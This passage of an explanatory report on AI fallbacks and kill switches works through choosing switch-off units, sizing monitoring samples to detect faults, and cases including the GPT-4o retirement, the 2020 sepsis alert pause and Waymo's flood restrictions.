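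Suppose there are three groups, and the single-group models score 0.54 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.40 for C. With a tolerance of 0.02, the operator compares each larger model with the best smaller model it could use instead:

| Model uses | PR-AUC | Best smaller model | Keep the larger model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.57 | A alone, 0.54 | Yes, it is 0.03 better |
| A and C | 0.55 | A alone, 0.54 | No, it is only 0.01 better |
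| B and C | 0.41 | C alone, 0.40 | No, it is only 0.01 better |

The operator keeps four models instead of six and never loses more than 0.01. It could also drop the model that uses only B, which runs only when A and C fail together. If such joint failures are very rare, sending those payments to a person may be cheaper than maintaining a weak model. With ten groups, an operator may be able to train and score all 1,022 models once. Keeping them in service is the larger burden, since every new version of the main model needs a new set of fallbacks.

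### People as the fallback

A person is the easiest fallback to write into a plan. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that a fallback that exists only in a document is not a control, and calls human oversight "fictional" as a fallback unless the firm still has the staff, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote the paper for UK financial firms, which must already show regulators that their important services can survive disruption.

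The paper sorts AI components by what the firm could do without them. A component is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, and *irreducible* if there is no workable alternative.

A component can become irreducible without anyone changing it. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that look for suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. The model is degradable as long as someone maintains the old rules, but it becomes irreducible once the firm decommissions them, even if the firm's risk register still lists it as degradable. In another example, a staffed contact centre can take over from an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, but the firm may see how well the assistant works and cut the staff the centre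 would need.

Shelby's examples are invented, and the paper has no data on how many fallbacks are fictional. But the reasoning is hard to dispute, and a firm can check whether its plan is realistic with simple arithmetic. If the assistant answers 8,000 questions a day and an employee can answer 50, taking over all its work would require 160 employees. Few firms would pay that many people to wait for an outage, since avoiding those salaries was probably one reason they bought the assistant.

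Finer units can reduce the number of staff needed as a fallback. If the firm can switch off one of ten equally common topics, only 800 questions a day go to staff, and 16 people can answer them. Fine units need more fallbacks, but each can be smaller. Switching off one topic is enough only if the fault is confined to that topic. If the language model itself is faulty, the firm still needs 160 people or a slower service, perhaps one that answers urgent questions first and calls the other customers back.

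Having enough staff does not guarantee that they can still do the work. The hospital could check this by hiding the tool's collapsed-lung results from the radiologists for one shift every few months while the tool keeps computing them. A second radiologist would see the hidden results and step in if a colleague missed a collapsed lung. The hospital would learn how many collapsed lungs its staff find without help, and how much longer they take.

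### Stopping safely

Stopping is an obvious fallback for a chatbot, where an interruption is merely annoying, but a machine that stops in the middle of a movement can hurt someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, concludes that no single response is safe in every situation. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop at once. A robot that is balancing may fall over, and one that is carrying a person or holding something hot or fragile may do harm if it halts.

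The survey recommends putting the robot in a state of minimum risk instead. That state depends on the task and on what still works. The robot might retreat slowly, set down its load, find stable support or continue with less force. It needs enough reserve power to do this, and local control of its balance and brakes because the fault may be in the network connection.

The unit therefore has to exclude anything needed for a safe stop. If one switch turns off both the model that plans a robot's tasks and the software that keeps the robot upright, using the switch will make the robot fall. The planner needs its own switch, and the balance software has to keep running until the robot is in a stable position.

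Software agents can have a similar problem. An agent moving customer records between databases may have deleted some from the old one before writing them to the new one. Stopping it immediately could lose those records. It is safer to design the job as small steps, each of which leaves the data complete, and to stop the agent between steps.

### Replacing a part or the assembly around it

Switching off and falling back are usually temporary. The operator eventually has to repair or replace the faulty part, and the size of the unit affects this work too. Maintenance engineers, who have studied this choice for physical machines, call the item that a technician swaps on site a *line-replaceable unit*. Parada Puig and Basten (2015) explain in *Defining line replaceable units* that the technician can replace either the item that failed or the larger assembly that contains it. One option may be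 faster but more expensive than the other.

Driessen, de Kruijff and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Design of Line Replaceable Units*, explain that a larger unit costs more to buy because it contains more parts. It also needs replacing more often, because the failure of any part counts as a failure of the unit. But it can be quicker to swap.

They illustrate their method with a laptop, using real prices and invented failure rates. Its heat sink costs $75 and its video card $250, and each fails once every ten years on average. Suppose replacing either one separately takes 45 minutes, and replacing both as one unit takes 20.

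| | Replace only the failed part | Replace both together |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements a year | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Parts cost a year | 0.1 × $75 + 0.1 × $250 = $32.50 | 0.2 × $325 = $65 |
| Repair time a year | 0.2 × 45 = 9 minutes | 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes |

The larger unit costs an extra $32.50 a year and saves five minutes, so it is worth it if a minute without the laptop costs more than $6.50, or $390 an hour. Most people would not lose that much. But Driessen and colleagues cite a 2001 estimate that a brokerage loses between $100,000 and $1 million for every hour its computer system is down. A firm with losses that high should swap whichever unit is fastest to replace.

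Parada Puig and Basten add the option of buying spare machines that work while others are being repaired. A firm with enough spares can use slower, cheaper repairs. In an AI system, the fallback serves the same purpose as a spare machine. If a good fallback is running, the operator has time to find the faulty component and replace only that. Without a good fallback, the operator may have to replace the smallest unit that is sure to contain the fault, which could be the whole system.

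With software, the drawback of a larger replacement is that it changes things that worked. The operator has to test them again, and some users may find the new version worse at what they need. Copying a model costs next to nothing, so there is no equivalent of the $250 video card.

Driessen and colleagues also advise against overlapping units. If a part belongs to two units, different technicians may replace different units, leaving once-identical machines with different contents. In their calculations, ruling out overlap added very little cost. Switches can overlap because turning a function back on restores the earlier state. The X-ray tool, for example, can have one switch for collapsed lungs and another for all lung findings. But a replacement stays in place, so each component should belong to only one replaceable unit.

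### The replacement of eight ChatGPT models at once

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it retired eight older models, including GPT-4o, whose April update it had rolled back. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers had no transition period and lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Old conversations continued with a GPT-5 model. Enterprise customers had about a week left with the older models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept access to the older models.

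An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the change would save users from picking a model for each task. That was a sensible goal, since many people had never switched from the default. In maintenance terms, though, OpenAI replaced the whole assembly when many of its parts still worked for their users. Willison quotes one user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work.

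Retiring the old models on launch day also removed the best fallback for GPT-5. The automatic switcher meant to choose a suitable GPT-5 model for each request broke for part of the day. OpenAI said, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Paying users could still select the slower GPT-5 Thinking by hand, but consumers who already had GPT-5 could not return to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

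On 8 August, one day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that subscribers to the Plus plan would get GPT-4o back. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Users could bring back several other old models by changing a setting. GPT-4.5 returned only for the expensive Pro plan because it needed so much computing power, VentureBeat reported. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed GPT-4o again. The reversal was probably easier because GPT-4o had never stopped running for API customers.

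GPT-4o's popularity did not make it a safe fallback. In the week before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. When OpenAI brought the model back, it restored those weaknesses along with the qualities users missed.

On the same day in August, OpenAI handled another retirement differently, giving users 30 days' notice that it would remove ChatGPT's older voice mode. Users objected during that time, and on 9 September OpenAI announced that it would keep the old mode while it worked on their complaints about the new one. OpenAI did not have to restore the old mode because it had not yet removed it.

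Most later retirements of models also came with notice:

| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven others | 7 August 2025 | As each account received GPT-5 | None for consumers |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | Three months |
| GPT-4o, after its return | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
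| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

The main improvement was that OpenAI kept old models available alongside new ones. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in November 2025, the older models stayed in a menu for three months so users could compare them. OpenAI also staggered some removals by type of customer. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and universities could use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

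Before retiring GPT-4o for the second time, OpenAI (2026) also tried to fix its replacements. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. The share among people who could choose it was probably higher, and with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

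Fifteen days is also hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Advance notice may not prevent such protests. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported on 24 November that some users were already complaining that the model's replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. But notice gives users time to test the replacement on their own work while they can still go back.

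These dates also matter to anyone who uses a supplier's older model as a fallback. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT in July 2026, and an organisation that relied on it there learned within five months that it would need another fallback. The operator's register of versions should list the supplier's retirement date next to the date of the last test.

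## Matching units to what monitoring can detect

A separate switch for collapsed-lung detection is useful only if the hospital can tell that collapsed-lung detection has failed. Sometimes this is obvious, for instance when the trouble starts right after a change to one component. More often, someone has to compare the tool's answers with correct ones and count the errors, and it can take surprisingly long to tell whether a high count is due to chance.

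According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after deployment in 2024, and most of those had no continuous detection of drift (a change in the data or in performance over time). Monitoring also requires someone to produce correct answers to check the AI's output against. Once a tool reports X-rays without a radiologist, the usual audits of radiologists' reports no longer cover them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

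### How many checked cases a test needs

Suppose staff check a batch of cases and raise an alarm if the number of errors is above some limit. They can go wrong by raising an alarm when nothing has changed, or by missing a real rise. The number of cases they need is approximately

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where

- n is the number of checked cases,
- p₀ is the normal error rate,
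- p₁ is the raised error rate that the test should detect,
- α is the chance of a false alarm when the rate is still p₀,
- β is the chance of missing a rise to p₁, so that 1 − β is the *power* of the test,
- z_α and z_β are the numbers of standard deviations that a normally distributed (bell-curve) quantity exceeds with probability α and β.

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single check, scored 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Dividing them by √n gives the typical random error in the measured rate. The alarm limit must be z_α of these random errors above p₀ to keep false alarms rare, and z_β of them below p₁ to keep misses rare. Setting these two positions equal and solving for n gives the formula.

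Suppose the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the X-ray tool's normal error rate, from 2% to 4%, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test (z_α = 2.326) and 90% power (z_β = 1.282). The top of the fraction is (2.326 × 0.140 + 1.282 × 0.196)², or about 0.333. Dividing by 0.02² gives 832 cases. In 832 cases, staff would expect about 17 errors at the normal rate and 33 at the doubled rate, and they would raise the alarm at 27 errors.

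### How long detection takes

The hospital's 400 daily checks include 100 for each group and ten for each finding. The table shows how many days it takes to collect enough checks, depending on how wide the fault is and how the hospital divides its monitoring.

| Error rate doubles in | One monitor for the whole tool | One monitor per group | One monitor per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 findings | 2.1 days | 8.3 days | 83 days |
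| One group of ten | 28 days | 8.3 days | 83 days |
| One finding | 2,570 days | 660 days | 83 days |

The first row is 832 divided by 400, 100 and 10. In the other rows, the wider monitors have more cases, but most of those cases come from findings that still work. A fault in one group raises the whole tool's error rate only from 2% to 2.5%, which takes about 11,060 checks to detect. A fault in one finding raises it to 2.05%, which takes more than a million checks, or seven years, to detect. The same fault raises the error rate of that finding's group to 2.2%, which takes about 66,000 checks to detect.

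Each level of monitoring is therefore fastest for faults of its own width. If a fault affects a share s of a monitor's cases, the rise in the error rate shrinks to s times its size, and because the formula squares the rise, the monitor needs roughly 1/s² times as many cases. A monitor that covers only the faulty part sees the full rise but gets only the share s of the checks, so it takes 1/s times as long. For a fault in one of four groups, this means roughly 16 times against four times the 2.1 days. (The first figure is nearer 13 in the table, because smaller rises also come with slightly less random variation.)

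Detecting a fault in a single finding takes nearly three months at best. To detect a fault in any one finding within eight days, the hospital would need to do 4,000 checks a day, ten times what it does now.

The formula can also be used to calculate the smallest unit that the hospital can monitor within a given deadline. If a doubled error rate may go unnoticed for 30 days at most, every unit needs 28 checks a day, or 7% of the total. A unit that size would cover about three findings. Methods that search for failing patient groups also need a minimum size. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) asks experts to set one in advance, together with the smallest drop in performance that matters, because staff learn to ignore alarms if they receive them for negligible changes.

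Larger faults take less time to detect. If the error rate for collapsed lungs jumped from 2% to 10%, the formula would give about 80 checks. An exact calculation, which is more accurate when so few errors are expected, gives roughly 100, or ten days. But the table assumes the fault is present from the first case in a batch. If it starts halfway through, the batch mixes cases from before and after the fault, and the alarm may not come until the next batch.

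A rise in missed findings can take far longer to detect than the table suggests, because only X-rays that show a collapsed lung can be used to measure how often the tool misses one. Suppose one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung and the tool normally misses 10% of them. Detecting a doubling of the miss rate to 20% takes 147 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If the hospital checked ten random X-rays a day, finding that many would take four years. The hospital would do better to find confirmed collapsed lungs in its treatment records and check whether the tool flagged them on the X-rays.

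Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show that a monitor that raises no alarm can be misleading when groups are small. They simulated patients for 16 disease-prediction tasks and compared the model's error rates between groups. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant in any task. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, enough to detect a gap of 33 points but not one of 11. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result, because readers otherwise can't tell whether "no significant difference" reflects equal error rates or groups too small to compare.

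### The price of false alarms

When 40 monitors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a round of tests, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% among the monitors, which leaves 0.025% for each. This raises z_α to 3.481 and n to about 1,363, so detecting a fault in one finding takes 136 days instead of 83.

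Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how the hospital counts false alarms. The 400 daily checks fill about 175 batches of 832 a year however they are divided, so one monitor for the whole tool and 40 uncorrected monitors for single findings would produce the same number of false alarms, just under two a year. With the correction, the 40 monitors together would produce one in about 37 years. That seems far too strict for an alarm that at worst takes one finding out of use for a while. Running all three levels of monitoring without a correction gives about five false alarms a year, which most hospitals could probably tolerate.

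A less strict approach is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends versions of this for operators running many monitors at once. It describes a trade-off among false alarms, delay, the number of checked cases and how finely the operator divides its patients. An operator can improve one only by giving up some of another, unless it finds a better way to use its checks.

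### Detecting faults sooner with the same checks

With the test described so far, staff must wait until the batch is complete. If they checked the count every day and stopped as soon as it seemed high, each check would add another chance of a false alarm. A *sequential test* sets its limits to allow for a check after every case. In the classic 1940s version, staff keep a running score. To test for a rise from 2% to 4%, they add 0.69 for each error (the logarithm of 0.04/0.02) and subtract 0.02 for each correct answer (the logarithm of 0.96/0.98 is −0.02). They raise the alarm at 4.5 and declare the tool healthy at −2.3. With the same chances of a false alarm and a miss as before, detecting a doubled error rate takes about 480 cases on average. For a single finding, that means 48 days instead of 83, though it can take longer.

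A related method, the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), suits continuous monitoring. Its score cannot fall below zero, so a long good record does not delay the alarm when a fault begins. Roy and colleagues tested one on 48 simulated streams of patients, each with a growing gap between insurance groups built in. Raising the alarm limit from the lowest to the highest of three settings cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also increased the average delay from about 1,800 patients to 3,400 and reduced detected faults from 41 to 38.

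The streams came from three simulated populations. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. Although these results come from simulations, they are a good reason for each hospital to set its limits using its own data.

Moving the checks helps more than any refinement of the test. If doctors start to complain about the collapsed-lung finding, the hospital can use all 400 daily checks on it and have an answer in two days. It can't monitor the other findings during those two days.

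Another option is to test the tool on stored cases. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, recommends artificial requests for services with too few real ones. The hospital could keep a few thousand X-rays with known answers and run them through every new version before anyone relies on it. This would reveal a faulty update within minutes, but not a fault caused by a new X-ray machine, since the stored images came from older machines. The guide also warns that successful artificial requests can hide a problem that affects only real users.

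Changes in the inputs are quicker to detect because nobody has to check any answers. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a monitor that compares each new batch of patient data with data from the hospital where the model was trained. With 25 patients per batch, it gave a batch from a different hospital a higher drift score than one from the home hospital 82% of the time. With 100 or more, it always did. When the alarm threshold was fixed in advance, the monitor needed batches of 500 patients to catch every batch from a different hospital, and it raised no false alarms. But different inputs do not always cause errors. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not in the opposite direction. An input alarm is therefore a weak reason to switch anything off,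 though it is a good reason to move the checks.

#### Partial pooling

Operators do not have to choose between treating all findings as one and treating each as if the others did not exist. *Partial pooling* estimates the error rate of each finding as a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across findings, σ is the standard deviation of a single check, and n is the number of checks on a given finding. A finding's own record gets more weight as n increases.

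Suppose the true rates differ by about one percentage point (τ = 0.01), σ is 0.14, and staff find five errors in 100 checks of collapsed lungs. The weight w is 0.34, so the estimate is 3.0% rather than 5%. If they find 50 errors in 1,000 checks, w is 0.84 and the estimate is 4.5%. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) gives the main reason for pooling, which is that separate estimates tend to exaggerate the differences between small groups. Without pooling, the finding with the worst record in a given month will often be worst only by chance.

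*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses the method to evaluate language models, whose benchmarks may have only a few questions on a given subject. It combines the model's score on each subject with a prediction based on related questions.

Pooling can also hide the sudden faults the hospital is looking for. It works well when findings differ slightly in performance, but if one suddenly fails, for the first few weeks its estimate will stay close to those of the 39 that still work. Partial pooling is therefore better for ranking units and deciding where to add checks than for triggering a kill switch.

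### Why monitors can be finer than switches

A switch needs a fallback, upkeep and tests, whereas a monitor needs only a count. A false alarm from a monitor leads to only a few hours of investigation, as long as nothing switches off automatically. The hospital can therefore have one switch for the ten lung findings, because a radiologist would take over all ten anyway, and still count errors for each finding. The vendor then knows where to look if the count rises for one finding, and if it rises for all ten, they probably share a cause.

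Detecting that some part is failing also takes less data than identifying which part. Singh and colleagues use this in a two-stage method. The first test checks only whether accuracy has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large group of patients. If it has, a second set of tests looks for the input variables that could explain the drop. They tried the method on a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, after moving it from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the patients. The tests identified the number of emergency visits as a possible cause, and the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After the researchers corrected it, the drop linked to the change in patients' data was no longer significant.

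The diagnosis was precise enough to repair one input without changing the model, but it required about 6,500 patients with known outcomes at the new hospital. Smaller faults are harder to detect, even with more data. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, the first test detected a fault confined to a small group only 56% of the time.

Monitoring can also be too fine-grained. A service with ten requests an hour shows a 10% error rate after a single failure, so Google's guide suggests combining the counts of several small services. A complete failure of one of them may then go unnoticed, so the guide recommends combining services that share a dependency, such as a database, and are likely to fail together. For the X-ray tool, the list of shared components from the search for units already shows which findings share a component.

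Switches that control smaller units than the monitors can assess are less useful, but they still have some use because some faults can be detected without statistics. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, proposes that hospitals and manufacturers define in advance which signals they must respond to. These include a monitored rate that crosses its limit, any manufacturer update that may affect performance, and a single case of serious harm, such as a patient who goes into septic shock without an alert. Signals like the last two could justify a switch for one finding even though its monitor takes 83 days to detect a fault.

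### The sepsis alerts of early 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of it. The model is part of Epic's patient-record software and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many patients across four health systems reached a score of 6, a common threshold for an alert. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but total daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

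The study reports a pause at only one of the four health systems, the University of Michigan, in April 2020. Fierce Healthcare wrote that the university paused the alerts entirely. Neither account mentions a hospital that paused them for only some patients or wards. The model seems to have kept running during the pause, since Wong and colleagues had scores from all four health systems up to 25 April.

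Nurses, rather than a monitor, prompted the pause by reporting that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A monitor could have confirmed the rise almost at once. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 9% to 21% takes only 98 patients, and the average hospital in the study had about 275 at the time. One hospital would have needed a little over a week to detect the smaller rise, to 11%, in the first week after the first case, or somewhat longer because many of the same patients are there every day. Alerts are easy to monitor because every patient is included in the sample and nobody has to check a diagnosis.

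But some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of them may have been at risk. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that even correct alerts can be too many for staff to handle, and that the usual response to an alert is designed for bacterial sepsis and may not suit COVID-19. The workload justified a pause, but the hospitals could not tell from the alert count which patients the model was wrong about. A narrower pause, perhaps only for patients with COVID-19, would have required checked diagnoses for patients with and without the disease.

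The hospital probably lost little by pausing the model completely. Liu cites an evaluation at an academic medical centre in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all patients. (Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the threshold for real use, Fierce Healthcare reported.) If the model had been more accurate, the hospital would have had more reason to look for a narrower pause. Choosing the hospital as the unit does fit the data, since the share of patients with alerts rose at most large hospitals but varied much more among small ones.

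### Halting an algorithm for one patient group

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower unit for clinical trials of AI. If a periodic analysis suggests that an algorithm harms one group of patients, the trial stops using it for that group and continues for everyone else. The halted group returns to standard care while engineers retrain the algorithm, then rejoins the trial.

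In one invented example, three months after deployment, a sepsis model's risk estimates become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The system automatically disables alerts for these patients. Investigators find that a change in the hospital's workflow has altered the timing of the model's inputs, so engineers recalibrate the model. The new version runs for seven days without showing its results to staff, then replaces the old one.

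The table above gives an idea of when this could work. Suppose a hospital checks 400 of the sepsis model's predictions a day, with the same error rates as the X-ray tool. If a quarter of the patients are over 70, they correspond to one group of findings in the table. A monitor for those patients alone would detect a doubling of their error rate in 8.3 days, while a monitor for all patients would take 28. A group that makes up one patient in 40 corresponds to a single finding, and its own monitor would take 83 days. The proposal therefore suits broad groups much better than combinations of characteristics, which can be where a model does worst. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the largest gaps were between combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest of those groups had only 30 patients in the test data.

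The seven-day silent test also yields too few cases from a small group to show whether a repair worked. A group with ten checks a day would contribute 70 cases, but telling a 4% error rate from 2% requires 832. For a group that small, a week is only long enough to find out whether the software runs.

Harm to patients takes even longer to establish than errors. Suppose 20% of the patients in a group normally die and the algorithm raises this to 22%. With the same false-alarm rate and power, detecting the rise takes about 5,340 patients, or almost a year and a half at ten a day. A trial with a control group would need several times as many. The people running a trial can halt it early for a small group only if they act on the model's errors or accept weaker evidence of harm.

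Weaker evidence may be acceptable, because a mistaken halt returns patients to the standard care they would have had anyway. But testing more groups makes a mistaken halt more likely. At each analysis, a trial that tests 20 groups with a 1% false-alarm chance each has an 18% chance of halting at least one without cause. Partial pooling would help. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers versions for trials with about 10 to 30 groups defined in advance, including one that handles overlapping groups, such as women and people over 70, in a single model. Fosset and colleagues suggest adding observational data from other hospitals when a trial has too few patients of one kind, if the patients and definitions are comparable.

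Some responses are milder than a halt. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends one of three actions for a group that an audit flags as high-priority: collect more data, use pooled estimates in the meantime, or restrict the model's use until further evaluation. Its measure of vulnerability varied more than tenfold across 145 hospitals, so it advises repeating the audit at each hospital.

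In the example from Fosset and colleagues, the halt covers only older patients, but the repaired version replaces the old one for everyone. This could harm groups for whom the old version worked. *Emerging algorithmic bias* used data from 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to track models that predict complications after surgery. After gaps between groups began to shift, updating the models for the whole population closed the gaps in some cases and widened them in others.

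Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of repair on a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall score (the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) from 69 to 73, but the retrained model scored only 42 in one group. An update confined to the affected group and the variables responsible raised the overall score to about 75, and the updated model scored 66 in the group where general retraining had made predictions worse. That group was small and the uncertainty is wide, so the exact difference means little. Still, a trial that halts an algorithm for one group could also release the repaired version to that group first and leave the others on the version that worked for them.

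## Switching off by condition: place, weather and topic

A hospital can easily halt an algorithm for patients over 70, because every patient's record includes a date of birth. Other conditions are harder to recognise. A driverless taxi that should avoid flooded roads has to identify them before it reaches them. A chatbot that should not help with biological weapons has to identify the topic of each request, and people who want such help may disguise their requests.

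An operator can switch off a function entirely with one action, and it stays off. If the operator switches it off only under a certain condition, the system has to check in every new case whether that condition is met. The switch therefore depends on whatever the system uses to check, which may be a map, a weather service or another AI model. That belongs on the operator's list of components, because if it fails, the switch fails too.

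### Missed conditions and false matches

Recognition can fail in two ways. In a *missed condition*, the system does not detect that the condition applies and keeps running, so the harm continues. Detecting the condition too late to prevent the harm also counts as a miss. In a *false match*, the system switches off when the condition does not apply, and users lose the service needlessly.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day, 100 of them at the bedside with portable machines, and the X-ray tool has become unreliable on those. The hospital sets the tool to switch off for any X-ray whose file is labelled "portable". But ten bedside X-rays a day have no label, and nine of the other 900 X-rays are labelled "portable" by mistake. The hospital could widen the condition to include every X-ray from a ward that owns a portable machine, or switch the tool off completely.

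| The tool stands down for | Bedside X-rays missed | Other X-rays stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the label | 10 | 9 |
| X-rays with the label or from those wards | 2 | 200 |
| All X-rays | 0 | 900 |

Widening the switch-off condition for the first time catches eight more bedside X-rays but stops the tool on 191 others, about 24 for each one caught. Switching the tool off completely catches the last two but stops it on 350 others for each. The first step is worth taking only if a wrong result does at least about 24 times as much harm as a missing one, and the second only if it does at least 350 times as much.

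Widening a condition reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better recognition can reduce both. If a technician corrects the machines' settings so that every image has the right label, the hospital can keep the narrow condition and make almost no errors of either kind. Improving recognition usually takes longer than widening the condition, so an operator may start with a wide condition and narrow it later.

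If the system cannot recognise a condition at all, the only way to avoid missing cases is to switch the component off for everyone. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek.

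The car had detected the flood, but on faster roads its software could slow down for deep water without stopping. Correcting this meant changing how the car drives, and Waymo was still working on that when it filed its report in May. As a stopgap, on the day of the incident it used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

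On 24 April Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Nobody had to bring a car in, because Waymo owned them all and had already applied the restrictions to every one on 20 April. The recall covered the whole driverless fleet, but the restrictions applied only on some roads in some weather. On 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the restrictions as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

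The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May, when a severe storm flooded streets and an empty Waymo car got stuck in Midtown. Waymo told the AJC, Atlanta's daily newspaper, that this was the only car that needed recovery, though the storm temporarily held up "a handful" of others. The flooding had started before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo said such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently did not keep its cars off the flooded streets either.

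The Next Web describes this as the failure of a software patch that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks earlier. But Waymo's filing dates the restrictions, which limited when and where the cars drove, to 20 April, a month before the Atlanta storm. The failure in Atlanta was thus a missed condition, since the cars were driving in weather that should have kept them off the road.

One passenger's journey suggests that the condition was also too narrow. A car carrying an AJC videographer got stuck three times, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck after trying to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. The recall was about faster roads, so a restriction limited to those roads would not have prevented this. The example also shows that pulling over is safe only if the car can recognise a safe place to stop.

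A condition based on weather would also miss flooding that forecasts can't predict, such as from a burst water main. The AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to flooding of that kind, and Waymo did not answer.

After the storm, Waymo switched to a much wider condition and paused service by city. By 21 May it had paused Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. A car can easily tell which city it is in, so the system no longer had to detect floods in those cities. But customers also lost every ride on dry roads, and the Atlanta pause lasted about a week. CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service* reported that the Atlanta service resumed the following Wednesday, and that Waymo would reopen each Texas city depending on its weather.

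Waymo could also have tried a middle option, such as pausing service whenever rain gauges or the cars' own sensors detected heavy rain, even without an official alert. This would have stopped many rides on wet roads that never flooded. It would have let service continue on dry days, but only if the measurements were quick enough for a storm like the one in Atlanta.

### Freeway construction zones

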